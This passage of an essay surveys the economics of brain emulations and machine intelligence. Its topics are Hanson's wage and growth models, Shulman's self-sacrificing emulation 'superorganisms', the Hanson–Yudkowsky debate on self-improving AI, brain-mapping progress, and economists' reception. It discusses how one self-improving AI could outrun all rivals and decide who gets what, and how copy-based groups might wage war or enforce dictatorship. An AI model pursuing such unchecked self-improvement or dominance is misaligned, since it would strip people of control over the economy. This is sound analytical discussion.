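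Hanson asked whom Hughes wanted to take from and whom he wanted to pay. Each copy of the lawyer Beth has only $2,000 after costs, but together the copies have $200 million. A human who lives on $20,000 a year from savings has more than any one copy but far less than all of them combined. If that human needs $25,000 a year to live, they fall short of subsistence, while Beth's copies can pay their bills. Hanson suggested that the poorest of all might be emulations that regulation prevented from existing.

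Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". When Hanson pressed him, he admitted that deciding whether to treat a family of copies as one very rich individual or a vast number of poor ones was a serious problem. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned toward counting copies separately. He also thought that because emulations would be cheaper to support, humans who had refused to become one would have a weaker claim to extra help with their living costs. Hughes largely agreed, but warned that treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving would be a political problem.

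Hughes was right that a tax on copies is not the only option, since most of the wealth would belong to owners of capital. Taxing those owners could pay for either grants of capital or a basic income. The reading guide to Bostrom's book mentions a proposal to give every citizen a diversified stock portfolio at 18, with temporary limits on selling it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares universal grants of capital with a basic income funded by a tax on capital income. The two can produce the same after-tax incomes only if the basic income grows as fast as total capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that. If the economy grew 90-fold in ten years, a basic income that rose by 2 percent a year would soon be a trivial share of output.

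Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. But investors can move capital abroad. An investor with equal amounts in two countries can respond to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after about eleven months at Hanson's growth rate of 45 percent. Trammell therefore expects effective taxes on capital to require international agreement.

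According to the reading guide, Bostrom argues that if everyone receives resources from a common pool at birth or creation, those who reproduce most will multiply until resources run short. Emulations could do this very quickly. If each copy received a basic income of $10,000 and cost $8,000 a year to run, a family could profit by making copies that did no work. Bostrom's remedy is to make parents provide for their own offspring. A government could also pay the income only to humans, whose numbers grow slowly, but that would exclude the individuals with the least money.

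## Cooperating copies and self-improving machines as rival accounts

Hanson's models assume that many machine workers compete with one another and that none is far more capable than the rest. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organization later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned these assumptions. Carl Shulman argued that copies of one mind might cooperate instead of competing. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to improve its own thinking might outpace the rest of the economy.

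### Copies that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), a *superorganism* is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to die for the group's aims. Shulman had presented the idea in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he compared such groups to social insects.

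An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for a task of under an hour, delete it, and start a fresh copy for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. A copy that cared mainly about itself would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. The group could also teach a million copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. Some methods would work only on the mind they were developed on, so rival lineages could not catch up by imitation.

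A superorganism could secure loyalty in much the same way. It would test a saved emulation in staged situations and inspect its software. Every copy of that emulation would then start with the same loyalties, and the superorganism would replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties.

Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them join a group of cooperating copies. A 2009 survey asked philosophers whether you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward survival, and slightly fewer toward death. Shulman notes that the question concerns only a successor, not a sibling copy that carries on after you are gone. Even someone who thinks deletion is death might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

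After that, competition would favor the superorganisms. Beth, the copied contract lawyer in the earlier example, costs $8,000 a year to run and agrees to be copied only if the copy will earn $10,000. Suppose a superorganism gets 30 percent more work from the same computer, and its members want nothing beyond their upkeep. The group could then do a year of Beth's work for about $6,150. The market price of that work would depend on who else is selling it.

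| Who does the legal work | Price of a year of Beth's work |
|---|---|
| Copies like Beth, competing | $10,000 |
| One superorganism, with Beths as its only rivals | just under $10,000 |
| Several superorganisms, competing | $6,150 |
| One superorganism with no rivals | $12,300 |

The last figure is twice the group's cost. That is the most profitable price if, as before, pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. A human lawyer who used to earn $100,000 is badly off in every row.

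The rows differ more in who gets the money. In the second row, the superorganism keeps nearly $3,850 of each $10,000 and can spend it on further experiments. Shulman points out that it would not need patents to protect this profit, because no member would defy the group by making extra copies. In the third row, Beth's copies cannot pay for their computers. Hanson had expected pay to stop falling at the point where workers refused to be copied on worse terms, but that limit disappears if the workers do not mind those terms.

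### War and policing

Shulman expects a country that banned superorganisms to fall behind countries that allowed them. His prediction depends heavily on how fast the economy grows, and he uses Hanson's faster figure of a doubling every few weeks. If one country doubles its output every four weeks and another every eight, the first gains a 90-fold lead in a year. With doubling times of 18 and 36 months, the same lead takes nearly twenty years, which gives the slower country ample time to change its laws or find allies.

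Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would face a 90 percent chance of dying, whereas a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day would see only a loss of hardware, which it could replace with the spoils of war. Its population would recover in a little over three months if it doubled every month, but if it doubled every 18 months, recovery would take five years and a third power could attack in the meantime.

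The same loyalty could make laws easier to enforce. In his debate with James Hughes, Hanson had doubted that governments could find every illegal copy. Shulman suggests a police force made up of copies of one tested mind, with as many as one officer per resident. That many officers would double the number of minds the economy had to run. The force could limit copying and keep wages high, or it could maintain a permanent dictatorship. Two countries that distrusted each other could use joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides watching one another.

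Shulman expects superorganisms to want some arrangement of this kind. Without it, any group that turned down a profitable change to its members' minds could go bankrupt, even if the change risked making them insane or altering their values.

### Why Hanson expected rivalry

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the argument shows, at most, that organizations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's. Species and human organizations often enforce shared values on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, but do so much less well across a nation. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. Shared values also take effort to maintain, because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances and someone has to detect and correct the drift.

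Constant replacement would also slow innovation. Suppose one copy of Beth learns tax law and another learns shipping law. If nobody can merge the two, a group that keeps a single template has to discard at least one. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than the best specialist in that job. A reader replied in the comments that members need to share only one value, putting the orders of the group's leaders above their own lives, and could differ in everything else. That would allow specialists, but they would still have to stay loyal while they learned.

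Hanson's most useful point is that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. Before being copied, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Emulations need property rights anyway, to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights within a family costs little more. The day-long copies in *The Age of Em* work on this principle.

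This answers the productivity argument better than the argument about war. A copy facing deletion may break its contract, and no court can enforce a contract between two powers about to destroy each other. Hanson also concedes that all the workers in a trade may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would find it easier to share values. He later estimated that a thousand such families of copies would earn most wages. These families would still compete, but each could be larger than any existing firm.

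### Bostrom's economy of many minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up both possibilities in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a world that no single machine or group controls. Much of the chapter follows Hanson in describing a world where copying is cheap, competition is Malthusian, and many workers exist only briefly. *Superintelligence 18*, part of the online reading guide to the book, summarizes the chapter's middle section, in which Bostrom is less optimistic than Hanson about the prospects of both humans and machines.

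Bostrom suggests that most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". The guide's author thinks this unlikely if people own some capital, keep it, and don't multiply too fast. Hanson's much richer humans live during a period of very rapid economic growth. Once growth has stopped, if total human income stays constant while the human population increases by 1.5 percent a year, income per person halves every 46 years. Both descriptions could therefore be right at different times.

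Bostrom also worries that competition would change the workers into something that cannot benefit from the economy. Minds might outsource more and more of their thinking until they were nearly alike. If consciousness did not help them earn wages, it might disappear. Hanson had assumed that nobody could take an early emulation apart, which prevents such changes at first but not permanently. None of them would alter the forecasts of wages or output, because buyers pay for the work regardless of what kind of mind or machine does it.

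In the discussion below the guide, one reader proposed a legal version of cooperation. All copies of a person would form one unit, which would have one vote and one basic income and would have to support its own members. A unit would gain nothing from making idle copies to collect payments. Other readers asked how a copy could leave a unit that mistreated it, and what would stop more efficient units from taking resources from the others. The proposer assumed a government strong enough to prevent that, and such a government could also enforce almost any other rule.

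### Could one project outrun the economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving machines in blog posts in late 2008, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

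The closest real case to a self-improving machine that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

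One failed team is a small sample, and its tools had limited effect because they helped with only part of its work. If that part was a fifth, even infinitely fast tools would have raised the team's output by only a quarter. Hanson similarly argues in IEEE Spectrum that better parts barely improve most whole systems. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve the part that does the designing, so it might speed up much more of the work, though experiments and construction would still take time.

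The dispute depends on two properties of innovation. Gains are *lumpy* if they come from a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones, and *local* if whoever makes them can keep them from everyone else. Hanson listed conditions that enlarge or shrink one competitor's lead. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers shrink it by spreading the gains. He thinks early life was very unequal, since one form eliminated every trace of any others. He thinks farming and industry were much less unequal, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

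Leaks matter because a small project needs time to overtake a large economy. Suppose a project begins with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles it every month. It needs about twenty months to catch up with everyone else. If its methods leak after six months, it will have only 64 millionths of the total, and competitors with far more equipment can start using the same methods.

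Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conditions and added others, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why an AI would build on its own successes more strongly than a team of people with tools would.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the dispute into a question about investment, asking how much more thinking a machine gets back when it uses its thinking to improve itself. I. J. Good had predicted an intelligence explosion without answering this question. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, identified the crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in a system's intelligence allows an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

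Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows when *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is above one, and dies out when *k* is below one. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

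Some steps in an AI's self-improvement are also slow, such as waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario therefore begins with the AI rewriting its own software or obtaining more existing computers, neither of which requires a new factory. He describes three cases.

| Return on thinking | What happens to AI | Effect on growth and wages |
|---|---|---|
| *k* well below 1 | Self-improvement soon stops, and machines cost more than people for most skilled work | Little change |
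| *k* slightly above 1 | Many AIs improve along with the rest of the economy | Output doubles in a month to a year, and people have some chance to react |
| *k* far above 1, without slow steps | One system improves faster than anyone can follow | One system, rather than a market, determines who gets what |

In the first case, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A machine that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain only to 6.915. Slow self-improvement alone would not protect wages, because employers would still buy a machine of human ability if it cost less than a person. Hanson's model would then apply even if no machine ever became smarter. The first case therefore protects wages only if machine minds are also assumed to be expensive.

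Yudkowsky attributes the second case to Hanson, though he adds that Hanson had not confirmed it. The best evidence for it is that economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, even though millions of clever people have been reinvesting their discoveries. Yudkowsky replies that those people could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so the record does not cover a machine that can.

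His own evidence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in ability required exponentially more effort. He calls this summary greatly oversimplified. Researchers or machines working on software might also meet obstacles in a different order than natural selection did with brains. Human evolution is evidence against the first case, but it provides little evidence about whether the gains would stay with one project.

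Later evidence has not settled the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as mixed, but finds some evidence that returns to software research could be high enough for software improvements alone to keep growth accelerating. That would remove one of the slow steps, but whether competitors could copy the software is a separate question.

### What better machines would do to wages

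Hanson's formal model can include machines that improve, as long as every owner can use the improvements. Suppose better software doubles the work a machine does every two years, while hardware prices continue to halve every two years. The cost of machine labor then halves every year, and so does the wage. With Hanson's other values, the continuous growth rate of output rises from 45 percent a year to about 83 percent, so output doubles every ten months instead of every 18 months.

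Lumpy progress changes the timing more than the final result. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) discusses a common forecast in which computers more powerful than a brain become cheap and the software follows within two decades. If the software lags, hardware keeps getting cheaper. In the earlier example, machine workers became worth building soon after year six, when their cost fell to the human wage of about $47,000. If the software arrives only in year sixteen, people are earning about $63,000, and a machine has to earn only about $1,600 to be worth building. Wages would then collapse as fast as employers could install machines, rather than halving every two years.

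If the gains are local as well, the model no longer applies. One owner would hold the best machines, and no competitor would force it to lower prices or pass the benefits on. A superorganism without rivals can be in the same position. The owner might hire people, pay them an income or ignore them, and the cost of a computer would not determine which. Hanson's advice to own a diversified share of the economy would offer much less protection, because the growth would happen inside a project whose shares the public might not be able to buy.

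## The premise that emulations come first, and how the dated forecasts fared

Yudkowsky's self-improving AI was one that people would design, but Hanson expected a copied brain to be able to do most human jobs long before any designed machine could. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he guessed that the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind for now and copy the brain.

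### Why copying looked easier than designing

Designing a machine intelligence requires discovering how thinking works, and nobody could say how many discoveries remained. Hanson's example was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that its makers had been filling for 23 years, mostly by hand. It held millions of entries, but he thought it unlikely that it would soon contain enough knowledge to acquire the rest by reading.

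Copying a brain avoids that search. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation had a well-defined goal that existing technology might reach by steady improvement, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they had to go.

The argument leaves out training. Developers can train a neural network without understanding it any better than the makers of an emulation would understand theirs, so training has the main advantage Hanson saw in copying a brain, and it doesn't require a scan.

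Partial progress toward a brain emulation might also help programmers build another kind of AI first. The roadmap lists AI among the possible uses of partial results.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson supported the premise with an informal survey. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in twenty years. His own estimate, for the work on probability he knew best, was 5 to 10 percent. The table uses answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and its last column extrapolates each one at a constant pace.

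| Subfield | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | 2013 | all of it | already past |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer. He therefore expected emulation to come first if it was possible within about a century.

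Other surveys gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same method to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Counting from 2020, the median estimate was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the 2016 group. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience had a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years' experience had a median of 24.

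Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers simply asked for a date tended to say thirty or forty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow subfields or from people who were hard to impress.

Acceleration could also explain the difference. Suppose a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace it needs another 380 years, but if its pace doubles every ten years, it needs about 39. Four of the nine people who answered Hanson's question about pace said progress was speeding up, as did two-thirds of the 2016 respondents. The calculation of two to four centuries does not take those answers into account.

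### What trained machines can do

The language estimates have fared worst. In November 2026, METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that METR can check. Completing such long tasks from written instructions requires a very good command of language, which models reached nearly seventy years before the earliest language date in the table.

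Economists have begun to describe their own work in similar terms. Jason Furman once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. This is one manager's judgment, and it still assumes a human staff.

No machine can yet do most human jobs, so the first to do so could still in principle be an emulation. That now looks very unlikely, because the most advanced emulation is of a fly.

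### How far brain emulation has come

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that the map is the largest so far by number of neurons, and that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach". The figures for mice and humans below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

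| Nervous system | Neurons | Largest map showing individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All of it |
| Mouse (brain) | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, or 0.2 percent |
| Human (brain) | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, or less than a millionth |

The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and experts had fully checked only 104 of them when the map came out. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At the finest resolution Zanichelli and colleagues consider, the images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

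The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map, published in 1986, to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

A brain map also has to be run as a simulation. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, in March 2026. Eon simulated 139,255 fly neurons, each following a simple rule for when to fire, and connected them to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. The connections in the model never change, so the fly cannot form memories. An emulated worker with the same limit could do almost no job, since even the copies in *The Age of Em* that exist for a single day have to remember in the afternoon what a customer told them in the morning.

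The largest simulation has 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain. A Chinese team ran it on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team inferred the connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimeters, so the model is not a copy of a brain and cannot contain any particular person's memories or skills.

#### What the 2008 roadmap got right

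Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time. The earlier date in each row is based on the assumption that prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
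| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 to 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years earlier. The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the second row is sufficient, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades before that. Neither date has passed.

It also named computing power and money for scanning as the most likely obstacles. Scanning is as large a problem as expected, but raw computing power has become less of one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second, which a single graphics processor can supply, although its memory is several times too small.

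The bigger obstacle is the lack of data on how neurons behave. A scan uses dead tissue, and nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once in full detail. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such recordings will never be possible in humans. Modelers would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

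This weakens the case for copying a brain without understanding it, because emulation still requires a theory of the mind's parts, even if it doesn't require a theory of the whole. Hanson granted in 2008 that models of every type of cell part might take longer to develop than scanners or computers, but he saw no reason to expect the remaining types to be harder to model than those already done.

Progress is slow partly because few people work directly on brain emulation, fewer than 500 by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. They suggest learning how structure predicts behavior in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains. AI may speed this up, in which case emulation would arrive sooner because AI came first. AI has already sped up mapping. Human work on each fly neuron fell from about 11 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes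 in a later one, largely because software now does most of the tracing.

### Hanson's later position

Hanson still defends the scenario, and in 2026 he gave a talk with the same title as the book at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. According to Foresight Institute's summary of an earlier talk, he suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century, with a transition of less than a decade.

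Hanson's case no longer depends on emulations coming first. In the blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that no single team will invent an AI that can do everything, because that would be a far bigger jump than any innovation in a long while. If other AI advances piece by piece, emulations should still find plenty of tasks to do whenever they arrive. He thinks the book would be relevant even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income at first.

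Even if AI progresses gradually, emulations may not get those tasks. Emulations and other AI would run on similar hardware, so cheaper computers would help both. An emulation would get a job only if other AI could not do the work or needed more computing to do it. An emulation uses computing to model everything a brain does, including much that a given job doesn't require. The longer emulation takes to develop, the fewer jobs are likely to be left that only a human mind can do.

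Hanson's formal growth model does not depend on any of this, because its equations contain only the cost of a machine and the work it can do. Trained AI would even simplify the 1994 wage argument, which depended on people being willing to be copied for low pay. A developer can copy a trained model without finding a volunteer.

### The forecast for 2025

The 2001 paper contains one date. Hanson cited his projection from past growth modes to show that very fast growth was not absurd. The projection's median estimate was that around 2025 the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years, or growing by 41 to 100 percent a year. At the end of 2026, world output is still growing by roughly 3 percent a year.

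A median forecast gives the event an even chance of coming after the forecast date, and Hanson said that the uncertainties were large. A missed date is therefore only mild evidence against the method. It is not evidence against the formal model, which gives no date and predicts ordinary growth for as long as people do most of the work.

Using the historical method, Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. No such departure has happened yet, so on that schedule annual doubling could hardly start before about 2030. A more abrupt transition, like the one to farming, could still come sooner.

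Spending on AI is large but has had little effect on output so far. Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. An economy growing 45 percent a year, as in the formal model, would add 0.3 percent in two and a half days.

This comparison is weak evidence of what the machines will eventually do, because Furman's figure measures the effect of building data centers, while the model's fast growth comes from what machines produce after they have taken over most jobs. The figure is also small partly because most of the money goes to imported equipment. Furman's remark that the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large" is more relevant, and it suggests that the economy is still in the model's first phase.

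### Are machine workers getting cheaper faster than Hanson assumed?

Hanson assumed that the price of computers halves every two years. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months.

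If every computer in the formal model became cheaper at this rate, output would double about every twelve weeks once machines replaced people. But growth before that point would be about 14 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has grown, instead of 4.3 percent. So Epoch AI's estimate cannot simply replace Hanson's figure. His figure is a price for all computers, most of which do not run AI, while Epoch AI's estimate includes better software as well as cheaper hardware.

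If the faster rate applied only to machine workers, growth before the switch would stay at 4.3 percent, and output afterwards would double about every three months. The cost of machine labor, and with it the wage, would fall by 92 percent a year instead of 29 percent.

There are good reasons not to treat this estimate as a forecast. It is for a fixed score on a test, and employers do not pay wages for test answers. A firm that moves to each new top model buys better work rather than the same work at a thirteenth of the price. Running costs may not fall nearly as fast either. Still, the evidence suggests Hanson's figure was conservative for tasks AI can already do.

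### Uneven abilities

Hanson's sudden flood of automation requires machines that are about equally good, relative to people, at most jobs. Trained AI is much less even.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The two models in the title are roughly equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but one scored 17 points higher than the other when graded by hand on these tasks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

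One organization's tasks are a narrow sample of the economy, but the result fits what Hanson said about machines that are not emulations. It counts against sudden, widespread automation in the near future, but not against his model of jobs, which allows the human advantage to vary by any amount.

Unevenness delays automation less when machines improve quickly. In the earlier example where the human advantage differs a millionfold, machines take about forty years to go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters. If their cost fell 13-fold a year, this would take less than six years.

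## How mainstream economists received the work

Growth economists could have checked Hanson's 1998 model as soon as he posted it, since it slightly modifies a model they all teach. Hardly any of them seem to have discussed it in print over the next fifteen years. When macroeconomists did study machines that replace people, they mostly started from other sources.

### Where the papers appeared

The 1994 essay came out in *Extropy*, a journal for transhumanists, who hope technology will free people from their biological limits. Hanson's 2022 list of his publications gives where the other works appeared and how often others had cited them by April of that year.

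| Work | Where it appeared | Review | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Uploads Come First* | *Extropy* | edited | 78 |
| *Is a singularity just around the corner?* | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | edited | 12 |
| *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* | no journal | none | 93 |
| *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* | no journal | none | 69 |
| *Economics Of The Singularity* | IEEE Spectrum | edited | 86 |
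| *The Age of Em* | Oxford University Press | peer reviewed | 151 |

Hanson's formal growth model is the most conventional economics in the table, but the list gives no journal for it. He posted it soon after finishing a doctorate on information and politics. The paper gives his address as Berkeley's School of Public Health, where he held a health policy fellowship, so growth theorists had little reason to know his name.

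Economics journals published his theoretical work on other subjects. By 2003, *Economics Letters* had published his paper on disagreement, and the *Journal of Public Economics* had published one on warning labels. But the only paper on the future of technology that he has published in an economics journal is his 2020 study with Scholl, which tests a hypothesis about automation against past data.

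People outside growth economics made the most use of the early papers before 2015. Sandberg covered the growth model in a 2009 survey of singularity models, Shulman used the faster growth rates in 2010, and Bostrom drew on the emulation economy in 2014.

### Early reactions

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson defended economics to engineers. He conceded that social theories are less testable than physical ones, but argued that economists often forecast well.

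On the blog EconLog, the economist Arnold Kling (2008) recommended the whole article but objected to its premise about brains. He argued that a brain depends on everything its body has been through, so an emulator plugged into his own body would not know how to catch a baseball. A reader replied that a copied brain would contain whatever the original had learned in its body, which is a fair answer if the scan is good enough.

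Another reader asked what it would mean for the world economy to double in a month. Kling answered that every month people would produce twice as much real stuff. He agreed that this was ridiculously fast by today's standards, but said the same was true of the last fifty years' growth by the standards of 1500. He therefore doubted the machine but did not dispute the growth rate, which Caplan rejected in 2016 while accepting the machine.

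Hanson later complained in his blog post *Robot Econ Primer* that economics bloggers, in a burst of posts, had treated the robot economy as if nobody had considered it before. He listed points that he thought "dilettantes new to the subject" rarely rediscovered quickly. One was that a robot economy would grow much faster, as in the textbook AK model, where output is proportional to capital and a shortage of workers never limits growth.

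A January 2014 San Francisco Fed working paper by John Fernald and Charles Jones, quoted in Mother Jones' *Is Our Robot Future Really All That Speculative Anymore?* (2014), states that growth rates "could explode" if capital can replace labor entirely. Fernald and Jones introduced the passage as speculative, and also wrote that in standard growth models it is "quite easy to show" that replacing labor with computers can raise the growth rate.

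### Nordhaus's condition

William Nordhaus of Yale was the first leading macroeconomist to write about the subject at length. He circulated a draft in September 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, three years after winning the Nobel Prize.

Nordhaus observes that modern macroeconomists had written a good deal about robots but "remarkably little" about a singularity, by which he means growth that rises without limit. He names computer scientists, such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, as its main advocates. He lists Hanson's growth model in his references, as an unpublished manuscript downloaded from a data science association's website, but never mentions it in the text.

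He first objects to forecasts based on computing power alone. Computers can improve at any speed without transforming the economy, because people can't eat information and factories also need labor, energy and materials. Growth takes off only if information and these other inputs are *elastic substitutes*, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Information then takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper.

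Growth rises only slightly when consumers shift their spending toward computers. If computers get 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, their share of spending rises from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent in a decade. Nordhaus finds that this is close to what happened. Because productivity grows ten percentage points faster in the computer sector than elsewhere, the extra 0.6 points of spending raise total growth by about 0.06 points. Even if consumers eventually bought only computers, growth could not exceed the computer sector's own rate.

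Substitution in production can have a much larger effect, because information capital helps to make more information capital. In Nordhaus's model, output comes from labor and information capital, and each unit of that capital becomes more productive at a constant rate. If the elasticity is below one, labor becomes the bottleneck and growth per person slows toward zero. With an elasticity of exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate. Above one, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and growth approaches:

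growth of output = improvement in capital + saving rate × output per unit of capital

The last term keeps rising as capital improves. Suppose capital improves by 10 percent a year, never wears out, and produces half its own value each year, and people save 20 percent of output. The capital stock then grows by 10 percent a year and output by 20 percent. About seven years later, capital is twice as productive, so the stock grows by 20 percent a year and output by 30 percent. After another seven years, output is growing by 50 percent a year.

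Growth in Hanson's basic model settles at 45 percent because land and other fixed factors limit it. Nordhaus leaves these factors out and defends this partly with the history of computing. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, needed about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop, and in recent years energy use per calculation has fallen about as fast as computers have improved. This partly supports Hanson's omission of running costs, though it covers only electricity, not space or materials.

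Nordhaus simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200 percent a year by year 80. Workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but total income grows so fast that they still become rich.

Nordhaus and Hanson agree on the explosion but disagree on wages because Nordhaus uses an elasticity of 1.25. With an elasticity that low, human pay would rise in Hanson's model too. Later in the paper, Nordhaus reaches Hanson's 1998 result for unskilled workers alone. He supposes that they are perfect substitutes for information capital and finds that their wage falls in proportion to the price of that capital.

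His historical example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. The young John D. Rockefeller was one of the best. Employers paid a premium for the skill until mechanical calculators arrived and demand for it disappeared.

### Six tests

If an economy were heading for this kind of explosion, certain trends should already be visible in its statistics. Nordhaus first looks for them in American data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. People have tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose relative prices fell fastest. This has lowered growth by about 0.1 percent a year, so it is no sign of an acceleration.

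He then applies six tests to production.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous |
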